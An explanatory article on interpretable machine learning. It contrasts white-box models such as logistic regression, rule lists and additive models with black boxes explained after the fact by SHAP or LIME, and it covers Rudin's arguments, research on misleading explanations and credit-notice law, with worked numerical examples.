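# White-box estimators: interpretable models and explainable neural networks in place of black boxes

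## What a white-box estimator is

A white-box estimator is a model learned from data whose fitted form a person can read in full and use to work out its predictions. It is also called a "glass-box model" or an "inherently interpretable model". Its opposite is a black box, a model whose computation is too complicated for people to follow or whose owner keeps it secret. The difference matters most when someone is accountable for the model's output. In *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018) cite banking, where regulators require the relationship between inputs and output to agree with business knowledge. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) cites FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trained its credit models with logistic regression, a simple and readable method, and gave interpretability as a reason.

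### Estimators and fitting

The word "estimator" comes from statistics, where it means a rule for estimating a quantity from observed data. Suppose a researcher measures 200 people in a city and averages their heights. The average is the estimate, the city's true mean height is the quantity of interest, and the rule "add up and divide" is the estimator. An estimator can also return a function instead of a single number, such as a formula that calculates a patient's risk from facts about the patient.

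Machine-learning software uses the word more concretely. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, an estimator is an object with a "fit" step. The user first creates the object and chooses its settings, such as the strength of a penalty on large coefficients, before the object has learned anything from data (Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues, 2013, *API design for machine learning software*). Calling "fit" runs a learning algorithm on the data and stores the resulting values in the object, where the user can print them. The same object then makes predictions for new cases. The library's designers considered using separate objects for the procedure and the fitted model but decided that this would confuse newcomers and be harder to maintain, so "estimator" refers to both.

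The library exposes every estimator's learned values, whether or not people can interpret them. In an example from Buitinck and colleagues, a user can change one name in the code to replace logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The logistic regression stores a short list of coefficients, while the random forest may store many thousands of branching rules. An estimator is white-box because of the form of its fitted model, which usually depends on a restriction built into the learning algorithm. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, explains that the algorithm has to limit its search to models that people can interpret.

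A feature is one input variable, such as age or income, and the target is the outcome to predict. In supervised learning, the algorithm receives past cases with known targets, called the training data. Training (or fitting) means choosing the model's values so that its predictions come close to the known targets.

### A prediction worked by hand

A hypothetical model estimates the probability that a patient will return to hospital within a month of discharge, using three features: age, number of earlier admissions and blood pressure. The model computes a sum *s* on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression uses this scale because a sum can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A logistic function converts *s* back into a probability: *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

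For one patient the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Part of the model | Contribution | Running total (log-odds) | Probability at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Age | +0.8 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Earlier admissions | +0.5 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Blood pressure | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.43 |

The prediction is a probability of about 0.43. A doctor who asks why it is so high can look at the three contributions, of which age is the largest. The computer added these same numbers to make the prediction, so they explain it completely. In a logistic regression, each contribution is a coefficient multiplied by the patient's value. In an additive model, which is more flexible, each contribution is the height of a learned curve at that value.

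The contributions add up only in log-odds, however. The 0.4 for blood pressure raises the probability by about nine percentage points when it is added last, as in the table, and by about five when it is added straight after the constant. Stating effects as probabilities therefore takes further calculation, even for a model this simple. The numbers also describe only how the model predicts, so they do not show that lowering a patient's blood pressure would keep that patient out of hospital.

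An analyst can test whether a readable part is really part of the model by changing it and checking whether the output changes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of transparent designs for language models, defines a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The invented model meets this definition, since lowering the contribution of age from 0.8 to 0.3 brings the total to −0.8 and reduces the probability to 0.31. The survey also counts some hybrid designs as intrinsically interpretable, although they give up part of this property for better performance by letting information also flow through a side channel.

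A readable model is not necessarily accurate. To measure accuracy, analysts hold some cases out of training and compare the model's predictions with the known outcomes. If training uses information about the held-out cases, the model will look more accurate than it is. scikit-learn's *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* calls this leakage. A common score for yes-or-no outcomes is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the patient above did return to hospital, and another patient with a prediction of 0.12 did not, the model ordered that pair correctly. Because the AUROC depends only on the order, raising the constant from −2.0 to −1.0 would not change it, even though the first patient's probability would rise from 0.43 to 0.67 and every other probability would change too.

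### Black boxes, and explanations made afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. Her example of the first is deep learning, and her example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release.

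Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Layers are usually fully connected, meaning that every node sends its output to every node in the next layer, so two neighbouring layers of 100 nodes each have 10,000 weights between them. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview* concludes that people cannot follow the exact route from input to output. The networks that Vaughan and colleagues call explainable have far fewer connections, which keeps their parts separate enough to plot.

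To understand an ordinary neural network or any other black box, analysts often use post-hoc explanation, which is a separate account of the model made after training. Three methods are especially common.

- SHAP computes Shapley values, which divide one prediction among the features by a rule for fair shares. The result looks much like the table above, with an amount for each feature.
- LIME takes a single case and fits a simple readable model that imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of that case. The simple model then serves as the explanation.
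- A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The software gives every row of the data the same value of that feature, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values.

All three methods leave the black box unchanged. Redrawing a SHAP chart does not change any prediction, so these methods fail the test that the hypothetical hospital model passes. Rudin objects that such an explanation can never be completely faithful to the black box, because a completely faithful explanation could replace it.

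Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations are less distinct than the terms suggest. *Methods Overview* gives the example of linear regression, where a feature's Shapley value equals its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product over the data. The post-hoc method therefore agrees exactly with the model's own arithmetic.

### Two senses of "white box"

"White box" has a second meaning, which concerns access to the model. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define a deep learning model as a white box if its parameters and architecture are known, and as a black box if they are hidden from the end user. They add that knowing the parameters and architecture does not by itself make the model explainable.

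Having a model's weights does not guarantee being able to read the model. When a developer publishes the weights of a large neural network, anyone can run the network and inspect every number in it, so it is a white box in the sense of Das and Rad. It is still not a white-box estimator, because nobody can use those numbers to work out a prediction by following the steps. Conversely, a readable model can be kept secret. If a lender scores applicants with a three-term formula and refuses to disclose it, the lender's staff can read the model, but to the applicants it is a black box of Rudin's proprietary kind.

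Some definitions cover both problems. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) quotes one by Guidotti and colleagues that counts a model as a black box if its internals are unknown to the observer, or known but uninterpretable. This is convenient as a general label, but the two problems have different remedies. Disclosure solves the lender's case completely but does very little for the network. A buyer who hears that a product is "white-box" should therefore ask whether the seller means that the model's internals are disclosed or that they are interpretable.

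### Degrees of transparency

Many systems fall between the two extremes. *XAI and XNN Conversion* (Dalli and Pirrone, 2022), a patent belonging to the Maltese company UMNAI, proposes a scale of white, grey and black boxes. The scale is based on model interpretability, which concerns a system's components, structure and behaviour, and output interpretability, which concerns only the result. A white box is fully interpretable in both respects, whereas a black box has an uninterpretable interior, though its output may be interpretable. The patent's example of a black box is a deep neural network. A user can understand the output "probability of default: 0.43" without knowing how the network produced it.

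The patent first describes a grey box as white in its output and black in its internal functioning, which hardly differs from its description of a black box. Its second description is more useful because it requires some interpretable components as well as interpretable output. A system that feeds the score of a large neural network into a short, readable sum would be grey in this sense. Dalli and Pirrone also define interpretability relative to an interpreter, normally a knowledgeable human, so the same model may fall at different points on the scale from white to black for a statistician and for a patient.

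Lipton's division is older and more widely used. He separates three grades of transparency, according to what it is that a person can understand.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. It means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The standard example is a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. How small it must be is a matter of judgement. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of sixteen interpretable methods, limited its standard decision trees to six levels. Following one patient through such a tree takes at most six questions, but the full tree can have 64 end points, so reading all of it takes much more work. Lipton noticed this difference and suggested that simulatability may need two versions,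 one for the size of the model and one for the length of a single calculation.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. This rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. An additive model with fifty features is decomposable if the features are meaningful, because anyone can look at the curve for age and see what it adds to the prediction, even though nobody can hold all fifty curves in mind at once. Lipton warns against trusting the parts too quickly, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

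Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's account, applies to the learning algorithm. Linear regression has it because training provably converges to a unique solution, a guarantee that deep learning lacks. A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), instead relates the term to the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output. Billa and colleagues follow this reading and give the example of k-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts from the most similar stored cases.

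The 2019 survey treats the grades as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not hold under Lipton's meaning. Symbolic regression, for example, searches mathematical expressions for a short formula that fits the data. Billa and colleagues class the resulting formulas as simulatable, yet they capped the search at 300 seconds, with no proof that it had found the only or the best formula. Such a search offers none of the guarantees of linear regression.

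Decomposability is the grade that matters most in practice for a white-box estimator. It lets a person read the whole model piece by piece and then put the pieces together for any given case, as in the hospital example. Simulatability is a stricter standard that only small models meet. No family of models earns either grade automatically, so the white-box label has to be justified for each fitted model. Lipton argues that a linear model with a great many features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Methods Overview* is stricter still, and would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear models and very short trees, if for anything.

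### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Authors define "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Vaughan and colleagues use the terms interchangeably, although they note that, strictly speaking, interpretability means understanding a result yourself and explainability means being able to explain it to someone else. Rudin contrasts interpretable models, which supply their own faithful explanations, with "explainable" machine learning, which builds a second model to explain a black box. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) defines interpretability as insight into the data and explainability as insight into the model.

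Zschech and colleagues collected definitions from thirteen works, and the definitions do not converge. One author treats the two terms as synonyms. Another reserves "explanation" for an accurate description of the mechanism behind an output, which is close to what Rudin would require of an interpretable model. This disagreement makes the name "explainable neural network" confusing. In Rudin's vocabulary, such a network is an interpretable model when Vaughan and colleagues train it directly on data, but it becomes the kind of explanation she argues against when they train it to imitate another model's predictions, a use they also recommend.

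## The case for a transparent model over an explained black box

Someone who has to justify a model's predictions can either fit a model that people can read or fit a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin argues for the readable model whenever a prediction can seriously affect someone's life, as in parole, medicine or lending. She says that explanations of black boxes are unreliable, and that black boxes are usually unnecessary because a readable model can often predict just as well. How far these two claims hold depends, respectively, on what the explanation is for and on the data.

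### Objections to explaining a black box

Rudin's most general objection is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, meaning that it cannot fully match what the model computes. If it did, it could replace the black box, so an explanation of a black box that people still need must be wrong somewhere. *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who restates this as a dilemma: if the explanations are always right, the system is not a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them.

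This reasoning applies to a surrogate, a readable model trained to imitate the black box in every case, but not to narrower explanations. A counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt", is a claim about one applicant, and the lender can check it by running the model again with the lower debt. The claim can be exactly true and still reveal very little about the rest of the model. Rudin objects that several different changes might each reverse the decision, and that the most useful one to mention is the one the applicant would find easiest, which the lender usually does not know. The explanation can therefore be correct but incomplete.

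Rudin adds that an explanation which agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. An analyst who wants to know which features matter overall loses little if the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten. A prisoner who asks why the board refused parole needs the explanation of that one decision to be right. Anyone who can run both the black box and the surrogate model used to explain it can check whether they agree about that prisoner, but it is much harder to notice when the surrogate reaches the same prediction from different features.

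Rudin's example of this is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the rearrest tool. Journalists there fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores. Their model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Suppose a tool adds four points for anyone under 25 and nothing for anyone older. A straight line for age cannot reproduce that step, so it gives the youngest defendants too few points. If one racial group has more young defendants, a linear surrogate will make up part of the shortfall by adding points for race, although the tool never uses race. ProPublica's model therefore could not establish what COMPAS computes. Rudin's objection does not show that COMPAS is fair, since a tool that does not use race can still produce very different results for different groups.

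An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin's example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier. For one photograph, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which part of the image influenced the network, but not how the network used it.

Another objection to black boxes is that they make it harder to account for facts the model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Publishing the list of inputs would be enough to warn them, but a readable model would also help them decide how far to adjust the score, because they could see how much comparable facts contribute. Adjusting the score by hand can still count the same thing twice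 if the new fact is related to one already in the model.

Finally, a model that needs many inputs is more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries per person. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided the outcome of bail hearings. Strictly, this is an argument for using few inputs rather than for transparency, since an additive model with 130 features would suffer just as many typing errors. Its readers would have a better chance of noticing one, though, because a wrong entry can show up as a strange contribution to the prediction.

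### Three rules in place of COMPAS

Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a four-line model that the CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) algorithm learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The reader goes down the model's list of rules and stops at the first one that applies.

1. A man aged 18 to 20: predict arrest within two years.
2. Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: predict arrest.
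3. Anyone with more than three prior offences: predict arrest.
4. Everyone else: predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives on the Broward County data.

CORELS chooses the list that minimises a single quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The analyst sets λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. For Broward County, it found the best list and proved it was the best in under a minute. Here "best" means the lowest total of error and penalties, so the proof does not show that the list is accurate enough to use in court or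 that it is fair.

Anyone can look for faults in the list, however. It predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A defence lawyer could ask the court what justifies that difference. The lawyer could not check the COMPAS formula for similar differences, because the company keeps it secret.

Experts designed COMPAS, which is not a machine-learning model, and Rudin thinks from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. The list therefore shows that three rules can match a long, secret questionnaire, which is a weaker result than matching a neural network. A better test came in 2018, when FICO held a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model, which predicted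 as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

### Why accurate simple models should often exist

Rudin also has a general argument that such results are not luck. It relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Let *F* be all the models that an algorithm could produce, *L*(*f*) the error of a model *f*, and *f*\* the model with the lowest error. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model in *F* with

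*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε

The Rashomon set contains the models in a class *F* that predict almost as well as the best one. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of *F* that belongs to this set.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler accurate model exists. Rudin returned to the reasoning in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). A large set may contain a ball, meaning one model together with every model sufficiently close to it. If simple functions can approximate complicated ones closely enough, at least one simple function lies inside the ball. That function is accurate because every model in the set is accurate.

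For example, the best model of a disease risk might be a curve over age with many small wiggles, each two percentage points high. If the data are too noisy to distinguish curves that differ by less than three points, a smooth curve through the middle of the wiggles predicts equally well as far as anyone can tell, because it is never more than two points from the best model.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise favors simple models in practice. Complicated models do worse on new cases when outcomes are noisy, so analysts switch to a simpler family, where a larger fraction of the models come close to the best. The paper offers this as a reason simple models so often match black boxes on tables of data from criminal justice, healthcare and lending.

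The argument depends on simple functions being able to approximate the complicated ones, which is plausible for a table with a few dozen meaningful columns and much less so for the raw pixels of a photograph. A function can also be simple in the mathematical sense used here but hard to read. Few people could read a low-degree polynomial in 200 features, for example. Even when a good simple model provably exists, finding it can be a hard computing problem. A large Rashomon set also has a drawback, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. Benchmarks are needed to measure how often readable models match black boxes.

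None of this helps someone who wants to explain an existing black box. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that approximating a chosen model generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, whereas fitting real, noisy outcomes does not. In the hypothetical case, a model fitted to patients can leave out the wiggles without losing measurable accuracy, but a surrogate that leaves them out is wrong by up to two points because it has to reproduce the black box's curve. This is probably the best reason to fit a readable model directly to the data.

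### Explanations that misled or disagreed

Experiments have shown how post-hoc explanations go wrong. In the best-known one, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that hid their own bias. LIME and SHAP both work by changing some of a person's features and watching how the prediction changes. The altered records often look unlike any real person, and a model can learn to recognise them. The researchers combined a biased classifier *f*, a harmless classifier ψ and a detector:

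- if the record looks real, predict *f*(*x*);
- if the record looks altered, predict ψ(*x*).

The detector was a random forest of 100 trees. The team tested the method on records of 6,172 defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifier's output depended only on race for the defendants and communities, and only on gender for the loan applicants. The explanations of the disguised models mostly attributed the decisions to a harmless feature instead.

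Later work has partly repaired this. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the attack and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect the bias substantially better. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) proposes a different explanation method and tests it on disguised models of the same kind. In one test, SHAP ranked race as the most important feature in 4.0% of explanations and the planted feature in 87.0%, while the new method ranked race first in 90.5%. SHAP still ranked race second in 40.5% of explanations and third in 9.5%, so an auditor who read the top three features would have seen race in 54% of them.

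The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports proofs that a firm can make an unfair model look fair even when the public can see its predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations. The survey concludes that this limits what such methods can guarantee, but that auditing with them can still be useful. The attack also requires a developer who wants to deceive and an auditor who cannot look inside the model, since an auditor with the code would find the detector quickly. A transparent model offers the same protection only if the auditor inspects the version the firm uses.

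Even when developers are honest, explanation methods can contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting in favour of approval.

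Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on models of four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

For the COMPAS data, the team used the top five of only seven features. Two lists of five drawn from seven must share at least three, so this score could never fall below 0.6. The stricter measures, which also compare order or direction, are more informative. On a classifier of news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top words in the same position. But on photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, agreed closely about which patches mattered. In a separate online study, the team showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses,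 people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods measure different things, so disagreement between them does not prove that every method is wrong. LIME measures how steeply the prediction changes near a case, while SHAP measures how far a feature moves the prediction from the average. A feature with a steep effect but an ordinary value can therefore rank high in LIME and low in SHAP. The methods disagreed even about logistic regression, which people can interpret without them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce the disagreement by training models so that the methods agree about them. This makes the explanations more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

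A readable model can be used to measure an explanation method's error, because the model's true contributions are known. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) fitted an explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from many small decision trees, to answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey. The model's task was to identify those who had had a heart attack. They then explained it with KernelSHAP and LIME, as if it were a black box, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the model's own. KernelSHAP put about 86% of feature pairs in the right order with 25 samples and about 94% with 500. LIME stayed at about 81% however many samples it had, and its ten most important features included only about six of the true ten. Some of the mismatch may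 come from different definitions of importance, since SHAP divides the effect of a feature pair between the two features. On this evidence, KernelSHAP with enough samples approximates the overall importance of features fairly well, while LIME approximates it poorly.

### The case for keeping the black box

An approximate explanation of a black box can be good enough for finding mistakes, because a developer can check each clue it gives against the data. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine and gave no information about the patient's lungs. She accepts that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this as well as an interpretable model would. But an approximation is not enough for someone who has to defend an individual decision.

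Readable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short rule list or points system is computationally harder than training an unrestricted model, and a subject expert has to decide what counts as readable. Rudin replies that for high-stakes decisions the extra work is a smaller burden than a flawed model would be. She admits that many organisations have no analysts who can do this work.

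Black boxes are also easier to sell than readable models, as Kayser-Bril points out. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but nobody would pay for three rules that a clerk can apply from memory. Rudin sees a conflict of responsibility, because the company profits from a complicated score while the defendant suffers for its errors. She concedes that a broad duty to publish models could discourage firms from developing useful ones, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that anyone can then use for free.

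Some firms defend secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise game the model. Rudin answers that a well-designed credit score should reward people who actually become safer borrowers, for instance by paying off debts. Her answer works less well for features that predict the outcome without causing it. If people who apply for loans at three in the morning default more often, applicants who know this can apply at another time without becoming safer borrowers.

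Selbæk and Hammer (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence against Rudin in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turned each explanation into a predictor. If an explanation captures what every feature does in the black box, adding up those effects should give roughly the black box's output. For SHAP, they took the amounts assigned to a feature across many cases, sorted them into 20 groups by the feature's value, and averaged each group to get one curve per feature. To predict a new case, they read each curve at the case's value for that feature and added the results to a constant. They fitted no weights, so the result depended on the explanation alone.

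They did this for 13 real datasets and four types of black box: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. They tuned and tested each one on 20 splits of the data. To check that the method measured something real, they shuffled the values along each curve. The rebuilt predictions then became worse than guessing the black box's average output.

The table below shows how well each predictor ranked the true outcomes. AUROC applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, which eight of the 13 datasets have. The additive spline model is readable and fits one smooth curve per feature directly to the data. Accumulated local effects are a variant of partial dependence that avoids unrealistic combinations of features.

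| Predictor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer lean toward disagreeing with Rudin for two reasons. The black boxes were more accurate than the additive model, ranking about 17 more of every thousand pairs correctly. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations also scored within 0.005 of the additive model, so the explanations contained almost as much information about the outcome. Someone using a black box with SHAP would therefore get the extra accuracy with little loss of insight.

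A proof supports this. If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation of the black box, measured by squared error. Whatever the curves miss is interaction between features, which no set of single-feature curves could show. The guarantee fails when the features are dependent. The paper estimates the resulting loss at 1% to 2% of the variance explained for typical data, but that figure comes from simulated data with mild correlation. On the paper's real datasets, the summed curves reproduced 70% of the variance in the black boxes' output, and refitting the weights raised this to about 81%, which suggests a larger loss.

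The results are also compatible with Rudin's view. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' output. The remaining fifth includes the interactions, which the paper identifies as the source of the black boxes' advantage. A user who reads the curves therefore gets better predictions but cannot see what makes them better, and the decision about a particular person may depend on the part the curves leave out. The additive model had no interactions either. A readable model with a few of them might recover some of the lost accuracy while letting the user see those interactions.

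Selbæk and Hammer do not claim to settle the debate. Their test cannot measure auditability (whether an inspector can check how the model works), recourse (whether people can find out what to change to get a different result) or contestability (whether they can challenge a decision). It also does not measure whether anyone understands the explanation, so an explanation spread across forty features would score well but be useless in practice.

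### When the law requires reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. According to a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* notes that, under guidance from September 2023, a lender cannot simply tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if the true reason is not there. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau restated the duty for machine-learning models on 5 May 2026, and that using a proprietary or "uninterpretable" model does not excuse a lender from it.

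These rules do not require a transparent model. The CFPB's archived post *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* explains that a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and describes the rules as flexible enough for AI. A lender may therefore use a black box if it can identify the true factors, which is difficult if SHAP and LIME give different ones. With an additive model, the lender can read the contributions directly, although it still has to choose a point of comparison, such as the average applicant.

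The April 2026 amendments to Regulation B, a US credit rule, weaken fair-lending enforcement, the protection of people whom lenders discourage from applying, and special credit programmes for underserved groups, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. The changes it lists do not include any to denial notices. Two organisations sued over the amendments on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Better Markets, a watchdog group, has separately complained that AI guidance from the OCC, a federal bank regulator, ignores the risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, as NJTODAY.NEWS reports in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

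Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that extend to those two activities. Seeing their data would help customers catch typing errors of the kind that worry Rudin, but they still wouldn't know how the model used the data.

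The European Union's main ruling on explaining automated decisions came from its Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked how the firm had reached it. The court held that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, the firm must explain to the customer "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how.

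Rudin had complained years earlier that the regulation did not make clear whether an explanation must be accurate. The words "actually applied" largely resolve this complaint, since a plausible account of a different calculation would not meet that standard. However, the Court did not require a transparent model, and it held that disclosing the algorithm or listing every computational step is not enough. A lender with a readable model would still have to explain it in terms the customer can follow.

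Rudin would like the law to forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Kayser-Bril has called for much the same. Rudin's milder proposal would let firms sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals go further than the American duty to give reasons and the European ruling.

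## Fitting one curve per feature

In a logistic regression, an extra year of age adds the same amount to the sum at 30 as at 80. An additive model replaces each feature's straight line with a learned curve. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), Lou, Caruana and Gehrke fitted an additive model to 1,030 samples of concrete. Strength rose almost in a straight line with the amount of cement but followed complicated curves for water and the concrete's age, so a single slope for age would have been misleading.

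### The additive model

The general form, for *p* features, is

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome for a case with feature values *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, *b*₀ is a constant, and each *f* is a shape function, the learned curve for one feature.

The link function *g* converts the expected outcome to a scale on which adding contributions makes sense. A length of stay needs no conversion, so each contribution is a number of days. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[*y*] is a probability and *g* turns it into log-odds, as in the hospital model. For counts, such as visits per year, *g* is usually the natural logarithm. Adding a contribution then multiplies the expected count, so a contribution of 0.7 roughly doubles it.

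*Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) introduced this form. Statisticians already used sums of curves to predict averages, and the new model combined those sums with link functions, which extended them to yes-or-no outcomes. Hastie and Tibshirani drew each curve with a smoother. For each case, the smoother fits a short straight line through the cases with the nearest feature values and records the line's height at that case's feature value. Using too few neighbours makes the curve follow noise, while using too many flattens real bends.

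An outcome reflects all the features at once, so the curves cannot be fitted independently. A procedure called backfitting fits the first curve to the outcome, the second to whatever the first leaves unexplained, and so on through the features. It then refits each curve in turn to what the others leave unexplained, and repeats this until the curves barely change.

Many later programs use splines, smooth curves made of simple mathematical pieces. They choose the curves that minimise

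squared error + λ × total curvature

where a large λ gives nearly straight lines and a small one lets the curves follow the data closely.

### Building curves from small trees

Lou and colleagues compared splines with curves made of tiny decision trees, and the trees predicted better on most of their datasets. Their tree-based method is the basis of the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released in *InterpretML*, an open-source Python package. Boosting builds a model from many small corrections, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

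The software first sorts each feature's values into bins, by default up to 1,024, with about the same number of cases in each. It then fits a tree with a single cut to one feature, giving one value to the cases below the cut and another to those above. It multiplies both values by a small number, the learning rate, adds them to that feature's curve and moves on to the next feature.

A made-up dataset of four patients illustrates one round. The task is to predict days in hospital from age and earlier admissions. The learning rate is 0.5, much higher than in practice, to make the steps easy to see.

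| Patient | Age | Earlier admissions | Actual days | Starting prediction | After the age tree | After the admissions tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| D | 70 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.25 |

1. Both curves start flat at zero, and the constant is the average stay, 6 days. The errors (actual minus predicted) are −4, −2, +1 and +5.
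2. For age, the possible cuts are 35, 50 and 65, halfway between neighbouring patients. The cut at 50 fits the errors best. The average error is −3 below it and +3 above it, so half of each goes into the age curve: −1.5 under 50 and +1.5 over 50.
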